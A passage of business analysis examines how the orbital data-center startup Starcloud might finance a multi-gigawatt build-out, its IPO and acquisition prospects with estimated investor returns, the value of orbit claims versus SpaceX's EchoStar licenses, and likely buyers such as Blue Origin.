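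But building and launching 2.7 gigawatts would cost about $25 billion at the prices in the table above, 55 times what Starcloud has raised. Starcloud would need long-term contracts with hyperscalers to borrow most of that, and it has announced none. One binding contract from a large customer would therefore be worth more to Starcloud than another funding round, and would show that at least one customer prefers it to SpaceX.

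Starcloud could also raise money by selling shares to the public, but stock market investors have become less enthusiastic since SpaceX's IPO. SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply from their peak by August, and Starcloud would be asking the same investors to buy shares in a company with higher costs and no rockets of its own.

An acquisition looks more likely than lasting independence at that scale. Suppose a buyer paid $5 billion in March 2030, after new funding rounds had reduced everyone's stake by a quarter. The March 2026 investors would get about three times their money, or 32% a year, slightly more than the return in the example. The August investors would get 1.6 times theirs, or about 15% a year. Microsoft and Amazon each spend far more than $5 billion a year on data centers, but they would probably pay that much for Starcloud only if Starcloud-3 had worked in orbit and they could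 get rockets to launch more.

Johnston also thinks that the best orbits will fill up and that whoever claimed them first will be able to sell them. That would make Starcloud valuable to a buyer even if its satellites were ordinary. A claim to an orbit differs from a radio license, though. The licenses that SpaceX agreed to buy from EchoStar, for cash and about 262 million of its own shares, give their owner protected use of certain frequencies. Starcloud has no license yet, has asked to use radio only as a backup, and wants orbits that the FCC has already let SpaceX use. No country or company can own an orbit under the Outer Space Treaty, so a buyer would be paying mostly for the engineers and the design.

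Blue Origin might be the most natural buyer. It could launch Starcloud's satellites at cost, which would remove Starcloud's main disadvantage, and Starcloud could save it years of work on Project Sunrise. SpaceX has the money but little need for Starcloud, since it has its own satellite. A purchase would also attract scrutiny from the regulators SpaceX has warned investors about.

If no buyer appears and Starship flights stay scarce, Starcloud would have to rely on military and satellite customers. It would then compete mostly with Kepler and Axiom. Its larger chips would give it an advantage over them, and SpaceX's cheap launches would matter less.
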